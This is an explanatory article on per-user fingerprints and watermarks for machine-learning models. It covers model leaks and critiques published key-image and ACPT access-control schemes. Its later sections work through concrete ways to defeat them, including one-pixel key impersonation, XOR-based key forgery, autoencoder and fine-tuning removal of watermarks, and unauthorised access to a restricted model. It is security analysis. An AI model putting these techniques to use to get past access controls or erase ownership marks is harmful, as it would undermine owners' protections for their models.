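# Per-user fingerprints for machine-learning models: controlling access and tracing leaked copies

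## Licensed models, leaks and where a user's identity can be placed

A user fingerprint for a machine-learning model is a string, code or pattern that the model's owner, meaning whoever trained it, assigns to only one user. The owner may want it to admit authorised users and turn everyone else away, or to identify whose copy of the model was leaked. Researchers often treat these two uses together, although a fingerprint that controls access well can be useless for tracing leaks. A "user" is anyone authorised to query the model, and a "customer" is a user who receives a copy of it.

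In late January 2024 an account called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It took prompts in the same format as the models of Mistral, a Paris AI company, and on one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, as VentureBeat reported. He described the files as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so as to start work with a few selected customers. (To quantise a model is to store its numbers at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware.)

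Mistral said that the model carried a watermark and that a customer's employee was the source, but not that the watermark had revealed the source. Mensch did not say how Mistral identified the customer, whether each customer's copy carried a different mark, or whether anybody checked the mark. Only a few customers had the model, so Mistral could have found the source by asking them, or the employee could have confessed. Mensch commented on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder reported in *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* that Mistral did not appear to be planning to have the files removed. In the thread under that comment, *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantising the files. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised.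 Mistral did not answer in the thread. The case is decent evidence that at least one company watermarks models before giving them to customers, but it provides no evidence that the watermark led anybody to the leaker.

### Classifiers, weights and triggers

Much of the research on per-user marks concerns image classifiers, which are simpler than language models. A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits, by doing arithmetic on the pixel values with a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A program runs batches of labelled images through the classifier and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct labels score higher. Anyone who has the weights and the recipe for combining them, which is usually standard, has the model, so leaking a model in practice means leaking the file that holds its weights.

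For each image, the classifier gives every class a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Someone who can read the model's weights has white-box access, while someone who can only send queries and see answers has black-box access.

The same training procedure can teach the model a response unrelated to its real task. A trigger is an input, or a pattern within an input, that the owner has trained the model to respond to in a chosen way. *PCPT and ACPT* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing methods by how the owner makes the triggers. Adi and colleagues used abstract pictures with randomly assigned labels. Zhang and colleagues added text or noise to ordinary images, or gave wrong labels to irrelevant ones. Zhong and colleagues trained the model to put specially made images in an extra class that the task does not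 need, so a model with N−1 real classes has N outputs.

Fan and colleagues build on this last method. They collect a set of trigger images, label them all with the additional class and mix them with 10% of the original training data. They then fine-tune, or train further, an already working classifier on this mixture. The original data keep the classifier accurate on its original task while it learns the new response. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the trigger images and counts how many receive the chosen label, which requires only black-box access.

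The additional class makes accidental matches much less likely. A ten-class model that wasn't copied will match a randomly assigned label about one time in ten, so an owner who relies on random labels needs many triggers before matches are good evidence of copying. The same model cannot output an eleventh class. The drawback is that anyone who counts the outputs can see the extra class.

### Hosted and delivered models

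An owner can keep the weights on its own servers and give users black-box access through a query interface. Every query then goes through those servers, so the owner can check the user's identity in ordinary software before running the model, and users cannot remove the check.

The alternative is to deliver the model to the customer's machine. Fan and colleagues give the examples of smart homes and self-driving cars, where embedded systems run the network locally because using a remote server would be too slow or would expose private data. Developers buy or subscribe to a software kit that contains the model and build their own products on it. Mistral must also have delivered its model to the early-access customer, since the employee had files to post. A customer who controls the machine can copy the weights and, with enough skill, remove a login step from the surrounding code. This is the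 main reason researchers have tried to build the check into the model itself, so that removing it damages the model.

After a leak, the owner may be the one who can only query the copy from outside, because the thief holds the weights and may offer the model as a paid service. If the model turns up on a public site, as miqu did, the owner can inspect the file.

Many companies now use an intermediate arrangement, in which a third party hosts the model for the owner. The weights leave the owner's machines, but no end user holds them.

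### What can leak

A user's key can leak, as ordinary credentials do. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes what investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant call "LLMJacking": criminals steal the credentials an organisation uses to reach a hosted language model, and some groups resell the access. Fraudulent charges in single incidents passed $100,000 a day, and at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. These were conventional credentials, but the image-based keys that researchers have proposed would have the same problem. A per-user key lets the model's owner identify whose key is in use, but in the LLMJacking cases the stolen credentials belonged to the victim.

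People can gain unauthorised access to a model without obtaining its weights. An authorised user may resell access or submit strangers' queries through its own account. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who described them as "some random Discord online forum". According to TNW, the group made an educated guess at the model's web address and exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and those of an outside vendor that held access credentials. Neither Fortune nor TNW suggested that the weights were taken. A per-user key could have helped Anthropic trace the access to the vendor's account, but not identify the people using it.

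The copy of the weights can also leak, as happened at Mistral. Something similar happened to Meta in 2023, after it released a language model only to approved researchers. *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (Nellis) reported claims on message boards that the model had reached unauthorised users. Meta replied that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not name the source of the leak.

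The most recent case involves intruders rather than a disloyal customer. Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 businesses. In early October 2026 intruders used its internal credentials to get into a number of client accounts, and on November 9 the company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese-language report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, says the material included incomplete model weights, and that the company had said in its first notice that it found no unauthorised access to models or datasets. None of the coverage mentions a watermark or any attempt to trace the material. If the owners had marked the copy they placed with Fireworks differently from their other copies, a match could have shown that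 stolen weights came from Fireworks, but not who broke in. An incomplete model may well have no mark yet, since an owner who adds the mark by fine-tuning does so near the end of training.

The owner can trace a leaked copy only by a mark in the copy itself. Per-user keys do not help if every user holds the same weights, and a key check leaves the owner no record once the model runs on a machine the owner cannot see.

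### Where the identity can sit

*Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes passive verification, where the owner proves ownership after a theft, from active authorisation control, where the owner tries to prevent unauthorised use. It lists 17 active schemes. Nine separate authorised from unauthorised users but do not tell authorised users apart. The other eight also manage individual identities, and they put the identity in quite different places.

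Some schemes put the user's identity in a key that the user shows once, before using the model. In one such scheme, the owner hides the user's string inside an image and grants access only if the string can be extracted and the model classifies the image into an additional class. Other schemes put the identity in every query. Wu and colleagues, for example, embed an imperceptible user code in each image the user submits. Both approaches work with a single set of weights for all users.

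A third option is to make each user's copy different. The survey describes a scheme by Chen and colleagues that encodes each user's fingerprint in the statistical distribution of the weights, and one by Wang and colleagues that trains different triggers into each user's copy. If a model generates text or images, the owner can also mark its output, so that a passage or picture found in public can be traced to an account or a copy.

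| Where the identity sits | What the owner has to examine | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| A key shown once | The key, at login | Whose key opened the session |
| Every query | The incoming queries | Whose key came with each query |
| The copy's weights or behaviour | The leaked copy, by reading it or querying it | Which customer's copy leaked |
| The generated output | Text or images found in circulation | Which account or copy produced them |

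For the last row, it matters how the mark is added. If the owner's server adds it after the model has produced its answer, a thief who takes the weights does not get the marking step. The stolen model's output can then be traced to a customer only if the owner has trained that customer's weights to produce the mark.

### Ownership watermarks and per-copy watermarks

An ownership watermark is the same in every copy of a model and shows whose model it is, while a per-copy watermark differs between customers. Fan and colleagues illustrate the need for per-copy watermarks with an owner who sells a model to Alice and Bob, after which a criminal, Eve, steals a copy from one of them and resells it. If the owner had trained the same trigger set into both copies, Eve's model would answer every trigger as intended. This would be strong evidence that the model is the owner's, but it would not show whether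 Eve stole it from Alice or Bob, because both copies answer the triggers in the same way.

Fan and colleagues therefore give each customer a separate trigger set and fine-tune the original classifier F once per customer:

F_Alice ← Train(F, D′ ∪ W_Alice)  
F_Bob ← Train(F, D′ ∪ W_Bob)

Here D′ is the retained tenth of the training data, and W_Alice and W_Bob are the two trigger sets with their labels. If Eve's model responds to Alice's triggers and not to Bob's, the copy came from Alice. The test doesn't show whether Alice sold it, someone stole it from her, or one of her employees leaked it.

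The owner has to make, record and store a distinct version for each buyer, so the work grows with the number of customers. The marks also have to carry enough information to tell buyers apart. A thousand customers require at least ten bits, which give 1,024 combinations. Because the copies differ, customers who combine theirs may be able to find or blur the marks.

The word "fingerprint" has several meanings in the original papers. Xue and colleagues use it both for the identity assigned to a user and for a trait that an owner extracts from a finished model, without having planted anything, to recognise the model later. Fan and colleagues use it for a user's hidden string when they discuss earlier work, for the owner's identifying information in their own scheme, and for the short digest that a perceptual hash computes from an image (such a hash is designed to give similar-looking images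 similar digests). Only a fingerprint assigned to one user can identify a user, and it can identify the source of a leaked copy only if the owner has put it in that copy.

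## The key image and its two checks

In *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class* (April 2021), Sun, Xue and colleagues at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed a scheme in which a user logs in to an image classifier by submitting a picture. The owner's software must be able to extract a listed user's string from the picture (the decoding check), and the model must put the picture in a class that the owner has reserved for keys (the classification check). They objected that most earlier watermarks showed whose model it was but could not tell one user from another. Many were also vulnerable to a then-recent attack, in which a thief uses a small neural network to clean the owner's trigger images before the stolen model processes them.

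Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented the scheme again in *Active intellectual property protection for deep neural networks through stealthy backdoor*, published in *Applied Intelligence*. A backdoor is a model's hidden response to a trigger, which here is a key image.

### Making the keys

The owner starts with pictures that have nothing to do with the model's task. For a classifier of clothing, Sun and colleagues used handwritten zeros, and for a classifier of animals and vehicles they used photographs of apples. The procedure has five steps:

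1. Write each user's string into a different picture, in a way that leaves the picture looking the same.
2. Label all of these pictures with one additional class, which is the same for every user.
3. Add the labelled pictures to the original training data.
4. Train the classifier on the combined set, so that it learns its ordinary classes and the additional one together.
5. Give each user one of the pictures, and keep a list of the strings.

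This produces a single set of weights. The clothing classifier now has eleven outputs, ten for kinds of garment and one for keys, and it has learned to classify the zeros as keys. Sun and colleagues write that the model learns from the features of the picture, not the string, so the classification check gives the same answer for every user. Ordinary software identifies each user by extracting the string and looking it up in the list.

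### Writing a string into the lowest bits

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. A greyscale image stores the brightness of each pixel as an eight-bit number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Flipping the last, or least significant, bit changes this number by only 1, less than half a percent of the full range, which nobody will notice. Least-significant-bit steganography overwrites these last bits with the bits of the message, going through the pixels in a fixed order. To read the message, the software collects the last bits in the same order.

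Sun and colleagues used the strings "user fp0" to "user fp99". The string "user fp7" has eight characters, counting the space, and takes 64 bits at eight bits per character. In the standard code for text, the letter "u" is 01110101. If the first eight pixels in the top left corner of a handwritten zero are black, with the value 0, writing the "u" changes their values to 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the pixels still look black. The other seven characters go into the next 56 pixels. A brighter pixel, with the value 200, stays at 200 if the message bit is 0 and becomes 201 if it is 1. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 lowest bits, enough for 98 characters, and the software can continue into the second-lowest bits for a longer message.

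Sun and colleagues measured the damage to the picture by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the new and original pixel values. Each flipped bit adds 1 to the sum of squares. Ninety of the hundred strings end in a two-digit number and so take 72 bits. On average, about half of the lowest bits should already be correct, which leaves 36 to flip. The expected error is therefore 36/784, or about 0.046, for a 28 × 28 grey image. A 32 × 32 colour image has three values per pixel, 3,072 in all, so its expected error is 36/3,072, or about 0.012. Sun and colleagues reported 0.044 for the grey images and 0.015 for the colour ones.

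The grey figure is close. The colour figure is higher than it should be, since it implies about 46 changes per image. The software probably writes more than the string. Docs.rs' *stego 0.1.4*, a public code library for the same technique, puts a 16-bit number before each text to record its length, so that the reading program stops in the right place. If Sun and colleagues' program does the same, the message for a two-digit user takes 88 bits and the expected colour error rises to 0.014. The length number would also explain the grey figure. In a black corner every lowest bit is 0, so only the 1s in the message change anything. The hundred strings with their length numbers average about 34.7 ones each, and 34.7/784 is 0.044. White backgrounds behind some of the apples could account for the small remaining gap in colour, because the lowest bits of white pixels are all 1 and the message has more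 0s than 1s.

So the string barely changes the picture. Sun and colleagues calculated the same error for three rival kinds of key image, which carry a logo, random noise or an adversarial perturbation (a small change designed to mislead a classifier), and got values between about 200 and 720. They concluded that their keys are better concealed, which is true of the string, but a handwritten zero among photographs of shirts and shoes is easy to spot with or without it. The errors also measure different things. In the rival keys the logo or noise is itself the trigger, whereas in Sun and colleagues' scheme the trigger is the whole picture and the error measures only the change the string makes to it.

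The string is also easy to destroy by accident. According to a HackerNoon tutorial on the technique, lossy formats such as JPEG can discard the bits that carry a hidden message. A user who resaves the key as a JPEG, or sends it through an app that compresses pictures, may no longer be able to log in. Sun and colleagues did not test this. The owner would have to distribute the keys in a lossless format and tell users not to resave or compress them.

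### Why the keys get a class of their own

The additional class came from the ownership watermark in *Protecting IP of deep neural networks with watermarking* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). If an owner instead stamps a logo on pictures of ships and trains the model to label them as airplanes, the model must learn an exception to the ship class, which can distort the boundary between the two classes. Zhong and colleagues reasoned that with a new label, the original boundaries can stay where they are and the model learns the features of the key images more easily. On three benchmark datasets, their method did better than existing ones when the added pattern was faint.

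Sun and colleagues kept the new label but dropped the pattern, using unaltered pictures from another dataset as key images. They also kept the ownership test, in which the key images serve as triggers and the share that match must reach a threshold chosen in advance.

Sun and colleagues call the ownership test reliable because the key images are private to the owner, but the login procedure gives those same images to users. Their experiments had a hundred key images and a hundred users, so no image would have stayed private. An owner could fix this by withholding some key images from users. The additional class is harder to protect. A thief who has the weights can delete the eleventh output, which forces the model to put every key image in one of the ten ordinary classes. This requires no training and should barely reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues argued that fine-tuning cannot remove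 the additional class, but they did not test deleting it.

### Logging in

When a user submits a picture w, the owner checks two conditions:

Extract(w) ∈ FP  
M(w) = ŷ

Extract reads the message from the lowest bits, FP is the list of strings the owner has assigned, M is the trained model, and ŷ is the additional class. The owner admits the user only if both conditions hold.

Each check can catch images that the other would pass. Anyone can write "user fp7" into a holiday photograph with free software, and the result would pass the decoding check. But the model should put the photograph in some ordinary class, so it would fail the classification check. A plain photograph of an apple may well pass the classification check, but its lowest bits will not spell out a listed string. The chance that random bits match one of the hundred strings is less than one in 10^18. Somebody who knows what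 kind of picture to use and how the strings look is a greater risk, because the conditions do not tie a string to a particular picture.

The design makes managing users cheap. To revoke a key, the owner deletes the string from the list, with no need to retrain.

The model answers ordinary queries the same way whether or not anyone has logged in, so the scheme controls access only while the owner hosts the model. The scheme also cannot trace a leaked copy, because all copies respond the same way to each of the hundred users' pictures.

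### A hundred users and two classifiers

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on two small, standard tasks. The first used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing, in greyscale and in ten classes. They added 100 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit dataset as keys and trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s. The second used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, in colour and also in ten classes. For this task they added 100 pictures of apples from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and trained VGG-16, a much larger network. The keys made up at most 0.2% of the training images.

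Adding the keys did not lower accuracy on the ordinary task. LeNet-5 scored 90.31% on the test images without the keys and 90.35% with them, and VGG-16 scored 89.07% without them and 89.22% with them. These differences, 4 and 15 images out of 10,000, are probably normal variation between training runs. Both models put all 100 key images in the additional class, and all 100 users passed both checks.

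The 100% authentication rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Extracting the string reverses the step that wrote it, so it will succeed every time on an unaltered file. The model was also trained on these same 100 pictures with the correct labels, and classifiers routinely learn a few hundred training images perfectly, especially when all of them show the same kind of object and none of the other images do. A working implementation should therefore score 100%, and a lower score would have pointed to a bug or a failure in training.

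### Fine-tuning and pruning

A thief may alter a stolen model to try to remove the owner's mark. Sun and colleagues tested two common ways of doing this. One was to fine-tune each model for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on 5,000 images, half of the original test set. They then measured accuracy on the other half. Both models still recognised all 100 keys, and ordinary accuracy was 90.34% for LeNet-5 and 89.36% for VGG-16.

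They also pruned the models by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. With less than 60% of the weights removed, LeNet-5 still recognised more than 91% of the keys and VGG-16 more than 99%. Beyond 60%, the keys began to fail, but the model's ordinary accuracy also fell, which would make the stolen copy much less useful.

An earlier experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, Namba and Sakuma (2019) tested nine kinds of key image, including one much like the zeros and apples. These keys were handwritten 1s that a CIFAR-10 model had learned to classify as "airplane". Namba and Sakuma pruned the model at different rates and then retrained it for ten epochs on a small set of ordinary images. The most damaging pruning rate for these keys was zero, so retraining alone erased the mark. The share of keys that worked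 fell from 100% to 1%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.4%.

The two studies allowed the thief about the same amount of data and got opposite results. The additional class may be the reason. The handwritten 1s shared a label with real airplanes, and retraining on real airplanes may have removed that association, whereas the apples had their own label. But the studies also used different networks and different methods of adjusting the weights, and Sun and colleagues did not report how large their fine-tuning steps were. They also reported no retraining after pruning. Running Namba and Sakuma's procedure on a model with an additional class would largely show whether that class explains the difference. A more determined thief could collect pictures of apples, label them with ordinary classes and fine-tune on those, which is a harder test than either study ran.

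### The autoencoder attack

Sun and colleagues most emphasize their scheme's resistance to the query-modification attack, which Namba and Sakuma introduced. In this attack, a thief runs a stolen model as an online service, and the owner, posing as a customer, sends it trigger images. The thief wants the owner's test to fail without giving paying customers worse answers.

To do this, the thief uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images learns to rebuild what such images contain and tends to lose anything else. Namba and Sakuma give the example of a picture of a dog with the word "TEST" on it, which the owner has trained the model to classify as a cat. The autoencoder removes the word, so the model classifies the picture as a dog and the owner's test fails.

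Rebuilding every query would make the service less accurate, so the thief first picks out the suspicious ones. For each image x, the thief calculates two numbers. One is the reconstruction loss, ‖x − AE(x)‖², which is the total squared difference between the image and its rebuilt version AE(x). The other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's class scores for x and for AE(x), a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The thief sets a threshold for each number so that 95% of ordinary images fall below it. If either number exceeds its threshold, the service returns the model's answer for the rebuilt image. Otherwise, it returns the answer for the original.

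On CIFAR-10, Namba and Sakuma's detector flagged at least 98% of the keys with logos and all of the keys with noise, but only 27% of the handwritten 1s. When they passed all the keys through the autoencoder, the share of logo keys that still worked fell from 100% to between 2% and 39%, depending on the logo, and the share of noise keys that still worked fell to 1%. All of the handwritten 1s still worked. On two other datasets, the autoencoder reduced the share of handwritten 1s that still worked to 78% for traffic signs and 68% for CIFAR-100.

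Two years later, Sun and colleagues ran a similar attack on their own keys and those of three rival methods. They trained an autoencoder on 10% of the training data and passed every key image through it. They did not report a detection step. The table gives the share of keys that produced the intended label before and after the attack.

| Key images | LeNet-5 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with a logo | 69% → 11% | 100% → 15% |
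| Ordinary images with noise | 25% → 14% | 99% → 16% |
| Adversarial images | 88% → 91% | 51% → 35% |
| Zeros or apples, additional class | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |

The comparison on VGG-16 with logos and noise is convincing, because those keys worked almost perfectly before the attack and hardly at all after it. The LeNet-5 results are less informative, because the noise keys worked only a quarter of the time even before the attack. By contrast, every kind of key in Namba and Sakuma's experiments started at 100%. Sun and colleagues trained all four watermarks with the same settings, which may not have suited the competing methods. The rise from 88% to 91% for adversarial images makes sense, because the owner trains the model to give these images their true labels despite the perturbation, and an autoencoder that removes the perturbation makes those labels easier to predict.

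Sun and colleagues attributed the drop to 85% on VGG-16 to the autoencoder, which rebuilt colour images less accurately than grey ones and so damaged some of the apples. Xue and colleagues, whose survey describes the journal version, say the scheme is resistant because the key images are clean pictures with no pattern for an attacker to find, and because the link between the pictures and the additional class is strong enough to survive slight changes. They add no measurements to support this. Namba and Sakuma's handwritten 1s support the point about clean pictures, but they resisted the attack on CIFAR-10 without an additional class. The choice of picture may therefore explain most of the result. Finding out how much the additional class contributed would require testing the same pictures with and without it.

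These percentages also cover only the classification check. An autoencoder recalculates every pixel, and a rebuilt value of 143 instead of 142 makes no visible difference but flips the lowest bit. A 72-bit string has almost no chance of surviving intact. Sun and colleagues did not report whether they could still extract any of the strings, and very probably they could not. This does not matter for the ownership test, because the owner is looking only for the additional class, but a login key put through the same process would be useless.

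### Pictures that nobody submitted

Every login attempt in the preprint came from an authorised user with a genuine key. Sun and colleagues did not report a false-acceptance rate, the share of unauthorised attempts that succeed, so a login system that admitted everybody would also have scored 100%. They argued that an outsider who does not know the method would struggle to forge a key, and they left collusion between key holders for future work.

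They also did not test the model on zeros or apples it had not seen in training. If the model puts most new apples in the additional class, the owner can add a 101st user without retraining, by writing a string into another apple. But then anyone with a photograph of an apple can pass the classification check, and the string is the only real secret. If the model accepts only the apples it was trained on, the check is much harder to pass, but every new user requires more training.

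The autoencoder results suggest that the model is not very selective. It accepted all of the rebuilt zeros and 85% of the rebuilt apples, although few of their pixels can have exactly matched those in the training images. A new zero looks far more like the other zeros than like a coat or a sandal, so the clothing classifier would probably accept it too. Sun and colleagues could have tested the model on unused apple images, since CIFAR-100 contains 600 and they used only 100.

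## How the wrong person can pass the two checks

Sun and colleagues submitted only genuine keys, so readers must estimate the false-acceptance rate from the design and from experiments on similar schemes. The rate depends mostly on what the intruder already knows.

### A stranger who guesses

Someone who knows nothing about the scheme can only submit pictures and hope. Suppose that the lowest bits of these pictures are random and that all hundred valid strings are 64 bits long. There are 2^64 strings of that length, about 1.8 × 10^19, so a picture passes the decoding check with probability

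100 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−18

or about 5 in 10^18. For the strings that Sun and colleagues actually used, the figure is about 6 in 10^19, because ninety of the hundred are 72 bits long. At a million pictures a second, the stranger would need some 57,000 years on average to find a match. The classification check adds almost nothing against such a person.

### Someone who knows the format

This calculation assumes that a person without a key must guess every bit. Anyone who knows that the strings run from "user fp0" to "user fp99" can write a valid one without guessing, because every number in that range belongs to a user. The strings are also not encrypted. If the owner had drawn a random 64-bit string for each user, knowing the format would not help, and the figure of 5 in 10^18 would be correct for anyone who had not seen a real key.

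Any authorised user can run the extraction program on a single key image, read "user fp7", and make a good guess at everyone else's string. Sun and colleagues argued that users would find it difficult to work out the hidden strings together, because all the key images are different, but this guess takes only one user and one image.

That user can also pose as another user. In the standard code for text, "7" is 00110111 and "6" is 00110110, so changing one pixel value by 1 turns user 7's key into user 6's. The rest of the picture is the same as the one the owner used in training, so it will almost certainly still pass the classification check, and the owner's records will show a login by user 6. The scheme's intended advantage over earlier watermarks was that it could tell users apart, but this works only if no user inspects the file's contents.

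### Whether any apple would pass

An outsider who can write a valid string still needs a picture that the model assigns to the additional class. Any picture of the same kind might work. This is an inference from Sun and colleagues' statement that the model learns the picture, not the string. However, Fan and colleagues ran a fairly close test on one of their own schemes, which also uses additional classes.

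Their trigger images were frames from a video that the owner had shot. To imitate a thief who has discovered what the triggers look like, they prepared twelve look-alike pictures and submitted four to each of ten models. Thirteen of the 40 attempts produced the additional class: 6 of 8 on LeNet-5, 4 on GoogLeNet, 2 on ResNet18, 1 on VGG-16 and none on DenseNet121. The look-alikes did not closely match the real triggers, averaging between 0.27 and 0.50 on a standard measure of structural similarity on which identical pictures score 1.

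Fan and colleagues were concerned with false claims of ownership, and they pointed out that the owner could still show that the look-alikes did not come from the video. Such proof doesn't help at a login, where the intruder only has to get in. The test may also understate the risk for apples, because frames from one video resemble each other and a model can learn a narrow class from them, whereas a hundred photographs of different apples push it towards learning apples in general. However, VGG-16, which Sun and colleagues used with the apples, was one of the stricter networks.

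An intruder doesn't need a high acceptance rate. If the model accepted one unfamiliar apple picture in a hundred, and each picture were an independent trial, an intruder who submitted the 500 unused apple pictures in the public dataset would have a better than 99% chance of having at least one accepted.

Broad acceptance is useful for an ownership watermark. *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes a watermark that also gives its triggers a new class. The owner trains the model on one set of triggers and verifies ownership with a second, possibly different set, which the model has to recognise with high accuracy. The owner can then make new triggers after the old ones become known. In a login system, the same property would let other people make keys.

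### The argument from secrecy

Xue and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the key-image scheme, argue in their survey that it resists forgery because a forger would need to know the additional class, the steganographic method and the exact format of the string, which even authorised users do not know. But Sun and colleagues published all three for their own experiments, along with the source of their steganography code. A commercial owner could choose a different picture and format, but would still have to send every user a working example of both.

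The usual objection to this kind of defence is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner can replace a key in seconds, but replacing a design may mean rebuilding the product, and too many people know the design for it to stay secret. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to watermarks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that any insider can leak the algorithm.

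They also measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the method. One of the eleven watermarks they tested uses pictures unrelated to the model's task, much like the apples, but with an ordinary label instead of an additional class. When an attacker who did not know the method fine-tuned a stolen CIFAR-10 model, 99% of the key images still worked. A second attacker, who knew the method but had neither the key images nor the original training data, trained an autoencoder to produce similar keys, which took between 3 and 12 minutes per class. After this attacker gave the new keys random labels and fine-tuned the model on them, only 17% of the owner's keys still worked. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding shares were 93% and zero. The experiment tested watermark removal, not logging in, but it suggests that much of the apparent strength of such keys depends on the attacker not knowing the method.

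Xue and colleagues write that an access-control scheme should resist an attacker who knows its mechanism. The key images do not meet this standard. An attacker who knows the format and the kind of picture only has to find out which pictures of apples the model will accept, and nobody has shown that this is hard.

### What Fan and colleagues objected to

In 2022, Fan and colleagues objected, among other criticisms, that the journal version of the scheme requires users to run the model to be authenticated, whereas strict control would authenticate them before they reach it. This is a fairly small problem on a hosted service, because the owner can run the decoding check first and reply only "yes" or "no". It is more serious if the service returns the model's answer to each submitted key. An intruder could then use the login page to search for pictures that fall in the additional class, and deal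 with the string separately.

They also wrote that the hidden string is unencrypted and contains nothing that connects the user to the owner, so an attacker may be able to forge a legitimate identity. The one-pixel change from user 7 to user 6 supports this. Better encryption of the keys would not address their remaining objection, which is that all users' copies are identical, so a leaked copy does not identify anyone.

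### ACPT, the proposed repair

Fan and colleagues' alternative, ACPT (active copyright protection and traceability), moves the login out of the model and into a separate piece of software, which acts as a gate. It works as follows:

1. The owner joins some identifying text of its own to the username, such as "HN" and "user1", and runs "HNuser1" through SHA-256. This is a standard hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking digest that nobody can feasibly reverse. A secret key then selects eight characters of the digest, which serve as the encrypted username.
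2. The owner embeds the eight characters in a picture by reversible watermarking. The software predicts each pixel from its four neighbours and stores the message by shifting the prediction errors, in such a way that it can later extract the message and restore the original picture exactly.
3. When a user submits the picture, the gate extracts the characters and restores the original.
4. A detector, which is a small classifier separate from the protected model, decides whether the picture is of the right kind.
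5. A validator converts the eight characters into 64 bits, m₁, and computes a 64-bit perceptual hash of the restored picture, m₂. To get the hash, it shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels, measures 64 coarse patterns of light and dark, and records whether each is above the average.
6. The validator compares m₁ and m₂ bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. This operation is called XOR and has the symbol ⊕. The result, I = m₁ ⊕ m₂, must be on the owner's list of legitimate users.
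7. If the detector and the validator both accept, the gate passes the user's queries to the model. If either refuses, the gate answers each query with a random class.

The hash is meant to stop somebody from copying a username into another picture. With four bits instead of 64, suppose the username is 1011 and the picture's hash is 0110, so the list contains 1101. An intruder who puts 1011 into a picture whose hash is 0011 gets 1000, which is not on the list.

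Each group of users also has its own gate. In the experiments, "Alice" stood for a group of 100 users with apple pictures and "Bob" for a group of 100 users with rabbit pictures. Fan and colleagues trained each group's detector on its 100 key pictures and 100 pictures of other things.

### Results and the forgery figure

The detector recognised all of the key images, as expected, since it had trained on them. A detector that has learned to separate apples from chairs and bees may well accept other people's apples too. Embedding the usernames caused a mean squared error of 0.701, which is larger than the lowest-bit method's 0.015 but still too small to see.

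With valid keys, the three protected CIFAR-10 models (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet18) were 87.87%, 84.49% and 81.68% accurate. Without them, accuracy was 9.26%, 10.50% and 10.00%. These lower figures are little evidence of security, because the gate gives refused users one of ten classes at random, which will be right about a tenth of the time. Security depends on how often the gate wrongly accepts someone, which Fan and colleagues did not measure. They hoped that random answers would keep intruders from noticing the gate, but an intruder who submits the same picture twice will usually get two different answers, assuming the gate draws a new class each time.

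Fan and colleagues put the chance of forging a username at 1 in 2,821,109,907,456, or 36^8, assuming that each of the eight characters could be any of 26 letters and 10 digits. But the characters come from a SHA-256 digest, which is usually written with only 16 symbols, the digits and the letters a to f. The right number is therefore 16^8, or 4,294,967,296, which is about 657 times smaller. An attacker who has one of the original photographs and a copy of the gate to test guesses on could try every username in about 72 minutes at a million guesses a second, instead of 33 days. On a hosted service that locks people out after a few failures, either number would be large enough to make guessing impractical.

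Guessing is also not the best attack, because XOR is easy to undo. Anyone who knows a value I on the list can choose a new picture, compute its hash m₂′, and embed

m₁′ = I ⊕ m₂′

When the validator combines m₁′ with m₂′, it gets I and accepts. In the four-bit example, the intruder with the 0011 picture embeds 1110 instead of 1011, which combines with 0011 to give the required 1101. The intruder needs only the embedding program, which uses a public method, and another apple picture that the detector accepts. Checking whether the eight characters could have come from a digest would make this harder, but the published algorithm does not do so.

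An intruder can calculate I from any one complete key, but somebody with a complete key can already log in. The more serious problem is that the owner delivers the gate to the customer along with the model. A gate that works offline must contain the list, so a customer who reads the list could make keys in the name of any user in the group.

### An ordinary token

Online services usually handle logins with standard cryptography, and one common tool is the message authentication code. The owner keeps a secret key and writes a message for each user, such as "user 7, valid until 31 March". A public algorithm combines the message with the key to produce a tag, and the user receives both the message and the tag. At login, the server recalculates the tag and checks that it matches. HMAC-SHA-256, a widely used version, produces a 256-bit tag, so the chance of guessing it is 1 in 2^256, or about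 1 in 10^77. A user who changes the 7 to a 6 or extends the date needs a new tag, and can't make one without the key. The system stays secure even if everything except the key is public, as Kerckhoffs required.

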